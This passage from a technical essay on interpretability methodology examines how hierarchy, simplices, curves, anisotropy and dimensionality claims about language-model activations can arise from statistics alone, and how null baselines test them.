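Two other results distinguish the trained matrix from a shuffled one. First, Park and colleagues held back 30% of each word list, and the held-out words project close to 1 on the concept vector in the trained matrix and close to 0 in the shuffled one. This test may be somewhat generous, since the lists contain plural and capitalised forms, and a random split can put "dog" on one side and "Dogs" on the other. Second, the vectors for sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" are similar in the trained matrix and nearly orthogonal after shuffling. The same objection doesn't apply here, because the siblings' lists should overlap little.

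In his reply, Park used Golechha and colleagues' lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", ten times the random scale of 0.022. Golechha and colleagues had expected opposites to have a negative cosine, but the hierarchical account predicts a positive one here, because joy and sadness are both emotions and so share a component. Park also found a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and "sadness" − "joy", so the right angle claimed for nested concepts does not extend to this pair.

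The surviving part of the original claim is that words in a WordNet category share a component in the trained unembedding matrix, and that related categories share more of it, so "trivial" is too strong a verdict on the paper as a whole. The right angles add little to this finding. In a random tree where each concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an independent random offset, the offset is nearly orthogonal to the parent because the space has 2,048 dimensions. Such a tree would pass the 70% test without any mechanism that keeps the concepts apart.

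The scope is also narrow. The right angles disappear if the vectors are centred but not whitened. Park and colleagues say that their way of choosing the whitening works only for the final layer. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the method also cannot handle concepts whose names span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

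### Why random points form simplices

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Similarly, up to 2,049 points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex unless one of them happens to lie exactly in the flat space through the others. So finding that three or four category vectors form a simplex is no evidence about the categories. Centring and whitening a small set of such points would also make all the edges equal.

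Golechha and colleagues make a related argument about the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points with non-negative weights. The hull of k points has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with k below 2,048 it has no volume in the full space, and another random vector falls outside it with probability 1. With more points than dimensions, the hull has volume, but they cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi which implies that a random vector is unlikely to land inside until there are on the order of 2^1,024 points.

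Comparing inner products makes that number less surprising. Among 256,000 Gaussian vectors in 2,048 dimensions, a typical vector x has an inner product of about 2,048 with itself. Its inner products with the others have a standard deviation of 45, so the largest is about 200. The inner product of x with any weighted average of the others is therefore at most about 200, which puts x far outside their hull. The same is true of nearly every vector, so nearly all of them are corners of the whole set's hull.

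Simplices could still matter if the words in each category clustered tightly at that category's corner, since arbitrary points can form a simplex without such clustering. Park and colleagues' theory predicts tight clusters, and Park describes the actual projections as slightly dispersed. But the published plots used concept vectors estimated from all the listed words, so part of the clustering is the effect already seen with 50 random words. A plot of only held-out words would be a fairer test.

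### Hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace any components that category words share to how often words appear near one another in text. They found that co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between words in WordNet. Their fitted curve gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for a parent and child, and 0.17 for siblings.

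Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, in effect finds vectors whose inner products match such a table. In a symmetrical tree, "animal" has the same inner product, 0.57, with "bird" and with "fish", so it is exactly orthogonal to "bird" − "fish". The calculation doesn't assume any principle about keeping concepts separate. Nava and Wyart prove that the principal components of such a tree are ordered from coarse to fine. In their example, the first varies only with depth, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

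They tested this prediction on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. For both word2vec and Gemma-2B, the leading components matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling the labels. They also applied Park and colleagues' measure to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent differences were near 0, similar to those for Gemma. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce the pattern. Nava and Wyart also claim that function does not drive this organisation. That is harder to establish, because a network could inherit a geometry from its data and still use it.

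### Curves from a random walk

Principal components can also impose a shape on ordered data, such as vectors from successive positions in a text or steps of training. A plot of these vectors on the first two or three components often shows a clean arc, which can appear even when the underlying process isn't low-dimensional.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot looks like for a random walk in which each step is an independent random vector. They proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, the first few components contain most of the variance, and every projection onto components is a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates sinusoidally along several axes at different frequencies.

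The shares of variance follow from a short argument. Write the path of T steps as a sum of cosine waves in time, where wave k has the form cos(πkt/T) and makes k half-turns between start and end. Taking the difference between consecutive positions multiplies the amplitude of wave k by about πk/T, since slow waves change little from one step to the next. These differences are the steps, and because the steps are independent noise, they contain every wave with equal variance. The path itself must therefore contain wave k with a variance proportional to 1/k². In a high-dimensional space, the random directions that belong to different waves are nearly orthogonal, so the waves are the principal components. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, which gives component k the share

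6 / (π²k²).

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Together they account for 83%, even though each step of the walk was in a new direction. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5 in the limit, regardless of the space's dimension.

Plotting the second component against the first gives the points (cos θ, ½ cos 2θ), up to scale and sign. These lie on a parabola because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. The arc looks like a process that sets out, turns and comes back, even though a random walk has no such stages.

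Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the paths of network weights during training, for a linear model on the CIFAR-10 image set and for ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. The variance was distributed over components much as it is in a random walk with drift, which adds a constant push in one direction to the noise. A training path that looks low-dimensional in a plot of these components may therefore be an ordinary noisy path. The same arithmetic applies to activations whenever successive vectors differ by roughly independent increments. In the residual stream, the increments are the layer outputs, which are unlikely to be fully independent.

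### Waves from smoothness

A random walk is only one kind of smooth data. Shinn (2023) warned neuroscientists that principal components can show oscillations in recordings that contain none. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical properties of the data, and that these need not match the most intuitive explanation.

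Smoothness produces waves when the covariance between two vectors depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence. If the sequence forms a ring, as months do, shifting every position by the same amount leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Sines and cosines are the patterns that keep their frequency under every such shift, so they are the principal components. Sequences with two ends behave similarly except near the ends.

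Suppose we arrange 100 independent noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions around a ring, then replace each one with the average of itself and its 24 nearest neighbours on the ring. In expectation, the first two principal components are a sine and a cosine that go round once, and together they hold 54% of the variance. The next two go round twice and hold 27%. A plot of the first two components shows a nearly perfect circle with the vectors in ring order, although the only structure in the data is that neighbours resemble each other.

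The order can still be informative. If a language model's vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, the model has learned which months are similar, and randomly relabelled months would not show that order. The circle's roundness adds no further information, because any similarity that falls with calendar distance in the same way for every month tends to produce it. Nava and Wyart's coarse-to-fine components likewise follow from a similarity that depends only on distance in a tree.

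### A counting curve tested by intervention

Some curves are supported by more evidence than a plot. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). To place a line break, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives tokens of varying length and no character count.

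Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count and found that the averages follow a curve through a space of about six dimensions. Nearby counts have similar average vectors. As the counts move apart, the cosine between their averages falls, then rises and falls again in ripples, which they call ringing.

Neither observation would be convincing alone, since character counts are ordered and smooth data give curves. Squeezing a smooth curve into a few dimensions also produces ripples in the cosine similarity between its points. For example, a ring that uses only the three lowest frequencies, with equal weight, fills six dimensions. The cosine between two of its points at an angle θ is (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3, which falls from 1 to −0.44 at about 75 degrees, climbs to just above 0 near 127 degrees, and drops to −0.33 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues interpret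 the ringing in a similar way, as the result of fitting into few dimensions a curve that keeps many counts apart.

The evidence for the curve comes from experiments that changed the activations. Removing the subspace that contains the curve mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks. Replacing the part of an activation that encodes one count with the average for another count changed where the model predicted the line would end. Further analysis traced how attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full. A random walk also produces a curve on a plot, but it gives no reason to expect these effects. The experiments establish that the model uses the subspace for this task, but they are weaker evidence that each ripple in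 the curve has a purpose.

### Building a null baseline

A null baseline repeats the whole analysis on data that lack the structure in question but share every other property that might produce the result. Most of the work is deciding what those properties are.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | every vector, the spectrum, the sizes and overlaps of the word lists | the link between vectors and meanings |
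| Random vectors with a matched spectrum | the mean and the covariance | clusters, sparsity, order and labels |
| Untrained weights | the architecture, the inputs and the tokenisation | everything learned in training |
| Random walk or smoothed noise | the order and the similarity of neighbours | any further structure along the sequence |

A shuffled-label baseline permutes the rows of the activation matrix and leaves the list of labels unchanged. It must then repeat every later step, including estimating the concept vectors. Shuffling only after fitting the directions to the real labels would miss the effect that gave 50 random words a value of 1. Where categories are nested, the estimates also need separate samples of words, as in Park and colleagues' 70% test, and all forms of a word should stay in the same sample.

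Shuffling the order of the vectors is a poor baseline for a curve. It leaves the principal components unchanged, because the covariance does not depend on row order, but it destroys the smooth path through the points, so almost any ordered data would look more like a curve than the shuffled version. A stricter baseline is a random walk with steps of the observed size, or noise smoothed until neighbouring vectors are as similar as they are in the data.

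Random vectors with a matched spectrum can be drawn from a Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance, as in the plateau experiments on GPT-2. The sample's covariance matches the data's only on average, and its eigenvalues will be visibly more uneven if the number of inputs is not much larger than the number of units. An exact match uses the singular value decomposition of the centred activation matrix, X = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are the principal directions, S holds the spread along each of them, and U holds the coordinates of the inputs. We can replace U with a random matrix whose columns also have length 1, sum to zero and are orthogonal to one another. Multiplying the matrices and adding back the mean then gives random vectors with the same covariance as the data. After whitening, this baseline no longer depends on the original spectrum, so comparing the data with it tests only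 for structure beyond the covariance, such as clusters.

An untrained network used as a baseline needs new random weights, but the same inputs and preprocessing as the trained network. Its unembedding matrix is random, so in the WordNet test it adds little beyond the shuffled-label baseline. Its hidden layers are a more demanding baseline, because two texts that share many tokens can have similar activations before any training. Untrained networks are also a common control in comparisons between models.

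Each baseline needs many random draws, because a single draw doesn't show the spread. If b of N draws give a value at least as extreme as the real one, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), so the smallest p-value possible with 999 draws is 0.001. In thousands of dimensions, even small cosines can be significant, so the difference between the real value and the baseline, in the statistic's own units, is more useful to report than the p-value.

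## Average cosine similarity and the claim that embeddings fill a narrow cone

Independent random vectors in hundreds of dimensions have cosines close to 0. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors for two unrelated words have a cosine close to 1. Researchers call this anisotropy, and many describe the vectors as crowded into a narrow cone. They also use "anisotropy" to mean uneven variance across directions, and several published disagreements come from confusing the two meanings.

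### Random pairs of words

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a similarity benchmark through each model, drew words at random from different contexts, and averaged the cosine similarities between their vectors at each layer.

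In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in deeper layers, although BERT's average was much higher in its second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from the word's characters alone, was not anisotropic. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and that strong anisotropy is inherent to taking context into account, or at least a by-product of it.

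The average cosine has a simple form. For independent draws x and y, the mean of an inner product is the inner product of the means. Applied to vectors scaled to length 1, this gives

mean cosine = ‖mean of x/‖x‖‖².

Average cosine similarity is the squared length of the average unit vector. It measures how strongly the vectors point in a shared direction from the origin, and it contains no information about how they spread around that direction.

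Ethayarajh knew that a high average cosine between random words would distort his other measurements, so he tried to correct for it. To measure how much context changes a word's vector, he averaged the cosines between occurrences of the same word and subtracted the average for random words. GPT-2's last layer scored close to 0, which he interpreted as almost maximal sensitivity to context. But a cosine cannot exceed 1, so if random words average 0.99, the corrected score cannot exceed 0.01, even for a model that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The low score in that layer therefore doesn't show how much context changes the vectors.

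### One coordinate fixed at 40

A single unit can produce most of this. Suppose a layer has 768 units, as in the smallest GPT-2. One unit outputs 40 for every token, and the other 767 are independent standard normal variables. The fixed unit adds 1,600 to every inner product and to every squared norm. The others add about 767 to the squared norm but on average nothing to the inner product. The mean cosine is therefore about

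1,600 / (1,600 + 767) ≈ 0.68,

with a standard deviation of only 0.014 across pairs. Centring sets the fixed unit to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, and the mean cosine drops to 0.

Every vector in this cloud makes an angle of about 35 degrees with the axis of the fixed unit, give or take 0.7 degrees. The vectors therefore lie near the surface of a fairly wide cone and leave its inside empty, so "narrow cone" is a poor description. The fixed unit carries no information about the tokens, and in the other 767 directions the vectors form an ordinary Gaussian cloud.

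Subtracting the average cosine does not correct the measurement as centring does. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 after centring have a raw cosine of 0.84. Subtracting the average of 0.68 gives 0.16 rather than 0.5, because the fixed unit still inflates both norms.

### Rogue coordinates

Real models turned out to resemble this example. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates with the largest terms and recomputed the cosines. The last two columns below give the share of the variation in the original cosines that the recomputed ones explain.

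| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top one | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 15% |
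| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | almost 100% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

In RoBERTa and XLNet, transformers of the same generation as BERT, between one and three of the 768 coordinates contribute nearly all of the average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the rest have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

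The last two columns show a more serious problem for anyone who uses cosines to find similar words. If the rogue coordinates were constant, they would raise every cosine, but the differences between pairs would still come mostly from the other coordinates. However, the rogue coordinates do vary, and they respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate almost completely changes which pairs count as similar.

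Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the other coordinates held useful information by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They standardised the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Unlike whitening, this keeps the correlations between coordinates. Standardising improved agreement with the human ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates vary too much.

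After standardising, cosines from the last layers also agreed with human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. Earlier work had found that they barely agreed, and researchers took this as a sign that the last layers had become specialised for the training task. The new result overturned that conclusion. The last layers did contain information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had dominated the cosine and hidden it.

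The further claim in *All Bark and No Bite*, that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a property of the whole space, depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the 768-unit cloud at random leaves the average cosine at 0.68 but spreads the shared direction across all the units, so none of them stands out. Multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages, looks like this. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, found average cosines of 0.24 to 0.27 in six languages, with no coordinate contributing more than about 4%. In the English BERT, the average was 0.34 and one coordinate contributed 38.5%. Both models have a shared direction, but it lies close to a single axis only in the English one. Looking for rogue coordinates therefore tests whether the shared direction is aligned with an axis, and a model with no rogue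 coordinates can still have a high average cosine.

Cosines can still be useful when anisotropy is strong. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) tested XLSR-53, a speech model trained on 53 languages. Random pairs of its vectors had an average cosine of 0.46, and one coordinate had an unusually large mean in nearly every layer. They write the formula as one minus the cosine, but in the text they treat the number as the cosine itself. They cut spoken words out of Spanish recordings and used cosines to search for each word in 1,000 recordings, ten of which contained it.

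In the best layer of XLSR-53, 69% of the top five results contained the word, compared with 28% for a standard acoustic representation. Both figures are inflated because the recording that supplied the query was in the collection and always came first. Without it, 61% of the next four results were correct for XLSR-53 and 9% for the acoustic representation. The search worked even in the last layers, where the cosines were highest and varied least. The matching recordings only have to score slightly higher than the others, and adding a constant to all the cosines would not change the ranking.

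### IsoScore and the second definition

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, object to the average cosine as a measure of isotropy altogether. In their definition, a distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, which means equal variance in every direction. The mean plays no part. Their score takes the n eigenvalues, rescales the list to length √n, and measures its distance from a list of ones. It then converts the distance to a number between 0, for a cloud that lies on a line, and 1, for equal variance everywhere. The algebra reduces to

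IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(n − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio, the soft count of directions that carry variance.

Two clouds show how far this definition departs from Ethayarajh's. In both, 767 coordinates are standard normal, and only the remaining coordinate differs.

| | Last coordinate fixed at 40 | Last coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, raw | 0.68 | 0 |
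| Mean cosine, centred | 0 | 0 |
| IsoScore | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The first cloud is strongly anisotropic by average cosine, and the second is perfectly isotropic. IsoScore gives the opposite result for each. A rogue coordinate in a trained model can have both a large mean and a large variance, so both statistics can indicate that the same layer is anisotropic, average cosine because of the mean and IsoScore because of the variance.

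Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, and every value was below 0.18. They therefore agree with Ethayarajh that these models are anisotropic, but they found no significant fall in IsoScore with depth. The two depth results are compatible, because a cloud can move further from the origin at each layer while its spectrum stays about equally uneven. They also reject the popular remedy of subtracting the mean vector, which Biś and colleagues had reported in 2021 to make the embeddings of several models nearly isotropic. Centring does make them nearly isotropic as measured by average cosine, but by construction it cannot change IsoScore.

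A third disagreement, which has less to do with definitions, is that Rudman and colleagues obtained lower average cosines than earlier papers. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and others had used as few as 1,000. Noise is unlikely to explain a large gap, because the standard deviation of a cosine is at most 1, so the standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. The choice of text is a more plausible explanation. For example, Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens that each come first in their input have a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. Short inputs have a larger share of first tokens, which raises the average.

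### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

One explanation for the shared direction is that training a language model repeatedly lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next, which pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens the same way. If that were the whole cause, models that take characters or images as input should mostly lack this shared direction.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured average cosine similarity in character-based language models, speech models and image models. Every character-based language model they tested had a high average in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest averages. In three speech models, every layer had an average of at least 0.2. Most vision transformers also had some anisotropic layers, but MiT was close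 to isotropic and ViT had low averages in every layer. Convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were mostly isotropic.

Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself causes the high average cosine similarity. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the inner products of queries and keys determine how much each token takes from the others. Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs whatever the size of the added vector, and a larger vector made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. In training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened. This fits the idea that training for sharp attention produces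 a shared direction, but it doesn't prove which one causes the other.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), concludes only that anisotropy "may be an inherent property" of self-attention under certain conditions, and concedes that the experiment on untrained blocks ignores training dynamics. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied directly in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They report that the larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have isotropic embeddings, and they connect the isotropy to the final LayerNorm.

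Much of this dispute depends on what "inherent" means. Pythia's final embeddings and the MiT result are both counterexamples to the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. But a single isotropic layer at the end doesn't refute the weaker claim that attention tends to produce a high average cosine somewhere in the network. The cosines reported by both sides don't show whether transformers use their dimensions unevenly, which is what IsoScore measures.

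Godey and colleagues also report that in some models anisotropy does not follow from drift, their term for movement of all the vectors in a shared direction. They correlated each layer's average cosine with the norm of its mean vector and found no significant correlation for several models. But the average cosine is the squared length of the average unit vector, so a high value always implies a shared direction. The norm of the unnormalized mean also depends on the vectors' lengths, which can change from layer to layer while the angles stay the same, so the lack of correlation is poor evidence against drift.

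### Current models and the choice of pairs

The figures that popularized the narrow-cone claim come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. In newer models, measured average cosine similarity ranges from about 0.02 to 0.8, depending on the model, the layer and which vectors the researchers pair.

The low averages come from input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, reports average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for the input embeddings of eight recent models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. At least about 95% of pairs had cosines within 0.1 of zero. The embeddings still have local structure, since the cosine between a token and its closest neighbour averaged 0.23 to 0.49. Comparing these values with those from GPT-2's last layer would be a poor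 way to measure progress between model generations, because input embeddings contain no context and last-layer vectors have passed through the whole network.

For hidden layers, the result depends on whether the two vectors come from the same text. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token vectors of many different prompts. The average cosine stayed roughly flat across layers, at about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 for a Pythia model. They left out the last layer, so the high value does not contradict Machina and Mercer's finding about Pythia's final embeddings.

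Viswanathan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in Llama, where cosine similarity rises over the layers. Their paper, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), studies all the tokens within one prompt. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a rise is expected in this setting because the model updates those vectors jointly and the same tokens influence them all.

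The formula for the average cosine shows how the two trends can coexist. Let m be the average unit vector of one prompt. The within-prompt cosine is the mean of ‖m‖² over prompts, and the across-prompt cosine is the squared length of the mean of m. If both use the same tokens, then

within-prompt cosine = across-prompt cosine + variance of m between prompts.

The within-prompt average is never lower than the average across prompts. The average across prompts can stay flat despite large changes inside each prompt. This happens when the tokens of each prompt gather around their own direction and those directions differ between prompts, which raises only the within-prompt average. The formula explains how a difference like the one between the two papers can arise, but it does not give the size of that difference because the papers used different tokens.

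A single token can also affect the average. In many language models the first token attracts a large share of attention, so it is called a sink token. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the cosine between other tokens and the first token rises across layers, while cosines with the token at position 50 show no consistent trend. The first token has little effect on the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where only 0.2% of pairs include it, but in a prompt of ten tokens it is in 20% of pairs.

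Researchers can also pair occurrences of the same token or of different tokens. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares distances between vectors with differences between the model's predictions, in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For identical tokens, nearby vectors increasingly corresponded to similar predictions in the later layers. For different tokens this correspondence broke down, partly because fluctuations in vector length changed Euclidean distances but had little to do with the predictions. An average over random pairs mostly reflects the second case, since almost all such pairs contain different tokens.

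Recent work still conflates the two definitions. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) introduce anisotropy as a high cosine between unrelated tokens, then say that this is consistent with vectors concentrating along a few dominant directions, which lowers the effective dimension. The cloud with one coordinate fixed at 40 has high cosines, but its effective dimension is not low. The paper's experiments concern a third quantity, the unevenness of the gradients that update the network during training. They found that directions taken from the activations captured more of that unevenness than control subspaces of the same dimension.

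They also looked at word frequency, the older explanation. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of text generators, the input vectors of frequent tokens moved less around their average position than those of rare tokens after the warm-up phase of training. The correlation between this movement and log frequency was about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, which are trained to fill in masked words, it was −0.2 and 0.1, so the frequency effect varies in strength across transformers.

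### Variance explained

Another common measure of spread is variance explained, the share of a cloud's variance that a simplified copy reproduces. If x̂ is the copy of x and x̄ is the mean, it equals

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖².

Subtracting the mean matters as much for variance explained as it does for cosines. If we take the cloud whose one coordinate is fixed at 40 and replace every vector with the mean, (40, 0, …, 0), the resulting copy explains none of the variance. But if we don't subtract x̄ in the denominator, the formula gives 68% for the same copy, which is exactly the average cosine before centring.

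The formula also doesn't specify how to average over tokens. Suppose nine tokens lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a tenth at 10,000. A copy that reproduces the tenth exactly and leaves a squared error of 50 on each of the others explains 96% if we sum the errors and the squared distances over all tokens before dividing, but only 55% if we compute the share for each token and then average.

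The definition of variance explained changed the result of Heimersheim's comparison between sparse autoencoders and K-means, a clustering method with K centres. In his first version, he copied the autoencoders' scores from a public website and computed the clustering scores with a different definition. Clustering explained up to 90% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations with a single dictionary entry per token, and only autoencoders that used more than 100 entries matched it, which looked like serious evidence against the autoencoders.

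A reader who could not reproduce the result found that Heimersheim had used inconsistent definitions of explained variance. The reader's own clustering explained 60% of the variance by one formula and 72% by Heimersheim's. After Heimersheim applied one definition throughout, the variance explained by clustering fell to 72–87%, about the same as for plain autoencoders. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, but this made almost no difference in this case. He no longer considers the comparison evidence for or against autoencoders.

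Heimersheim then tried random data as a baseline and tentatively reported that the clusters explained 70 to 85% of the variance, warning that he had not checked the code. A score that high is impossible for a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 512 of the model's dimensions. By a bound from information theory, K centres can explain at most 1 − K^(−2/d) of the variance in d such dimensions, which is about 4% for the largest number of centres he used, roughly 16,000. Either his random data had most of its variance in a few directions, or the code was wrong. In the first case, the high score for real activations may also reflect uneven variance across directions more than any clusters.

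## Counting the directions that carry variance

Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, which is one of several ways to turn a spectrum into a count of directions. The plainest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero, but a direction with a billionth of the variance adds as much to the rank as the largest one. Softer counts use each direction's share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ. Three are common:

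- The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 1/Σpᵢ².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
- The 90% count is the smallest number of leading principal components whose shares add up to at least 0.9.

For k equal eigenvalues, the participation ratio and effective rank are both exactly k, and the 90% count is 0.9k, rounded up. The four-point example had eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5, so their shares of the variance are 0.9 and 0.1. Its participation ratio is 1.22, its effective rank is 1.38, and its 90% count is 1.

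### Two spectra that change places

Spectrum A has one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 1. Spectrum B has sixty eigenvalues of 1. The last column of the table shows B with an added tail of 3,000 directions, each with a variance of 0.004.

| | Spectrum A | Spectrum B | B with a faint tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 52.6 | 60 | 86 |
| Effective rank | 79.4 | 60 | 181 |
| 90% count | 81 | 54 | 1,260 |
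| Rank | 91 | 60 | 3,060 |

B has more dimensions than A by participation ratio, but fewer by effective rank and the 90% count. The large eigenvalue in A causes the disagreement. It holds 10% of the variance but supplies 53% of Σp², because the participation ratio squares the shares. It supplies only 5% of the entropy used to compute the effective rank. The 90% count depends mostly on how many small directions are needed to reach the threshold, so the large eigenvalue lowers the count by only a few components.

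The faint tail has the opposite effect. Each of its directions has 0.4% of the variance of a main direction, and together they hold a sixth of the total variance. They raise the participation ratio by less than 50%, triple the effective rank and multiply the 90% count by 23. The 90% count is therefore a poor choice when a layer has thousands of weak directions of no interest, but it is the right one for deciding how many components to keep in a compressed copy.

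Rank, effective rank and participation ratio are all given by (Σp^q)^(1/(1−q)), with q = 0, q → 1 and q = 2 respectively. Raising q gives larger shares p more weight, and the ranking of A and B reverses at q ≈ 1.76. The definition of effective rank also varies. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced it in 2007, computed the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Their version gives 89.6 for A instead of 79.4.

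*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that if the participation ratio is D, the D largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. This rule of thumb for typical data doesn't hold for A, whose 53 largest components explain 62% of the variance, or for B, whose 60 largest explain all of it.

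### Centring

A count of directions can depend heavily on the mean. For the cloud with one coordinate fixed at 40 and 767 standard normal coordinates, the matrix of average products without centring has one eigenvalue of 1,600 and 767 eigenvalues of 1. Centring reduces the largest eigenvalue to 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 767 |
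| Effective rank | 16 | 767 |
| 90% count | 532 | 691 |

The participation ratio changes by a factor of 350 because the mean acts as one very large eigenvalue. Papers do not always show whether they removed the mean. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines the "empirical feature covariance matrix" as the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ, where f(x) is the activation vector for input x. This average is a covariance matrix only if the features have zero mean.

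The dimensionality also generally depends on which mean is subtracted. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs gives what Chun and colleagues call task dimensionality, which describes how the activations spread out across inputs. Subtracting each input's mean over the units gives neuron dimensionality. In the four-point example, task dimensionality is 1.22. Neuron dimensionality is exactly 1, because subtracting the average of each point's two entries moves every point onto the line through the origin and (1, −1).

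### The participation ratio sets the spread of cosines

Take two independent draws x and y from a centred cloud. In principal coordinates their inner product is Σxᵢyᵢ, where term i has mean 0 and variance λᵢ². The terms are uncorrelated, so the mean squared inner product is Σλ². The product of the two squared norms averages (Σλ)². Dividing one by the other gives

mean squared cosine ≈ Σλ²/(Σλ)² = 1/PR,

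so the cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√PR. The approximation is good when the norms vary little, which for a Gaussian cloud means that the participation ratio is large.

With a participation ratio (PR) of 20, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.22, whether the layer has 100 units or 10,000. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero if the variance is equal in every direction, but less than half a standard deviation from zero if the PR is 20. Researchers who compare the cosines in a real layer with 1/√d will therefore find significant similarities almost everywhere. The ratio that determines whether distances concentrate, 2Σλ²/(Σλ)², also depends only on the participation ratio, since it equals 2/PR.

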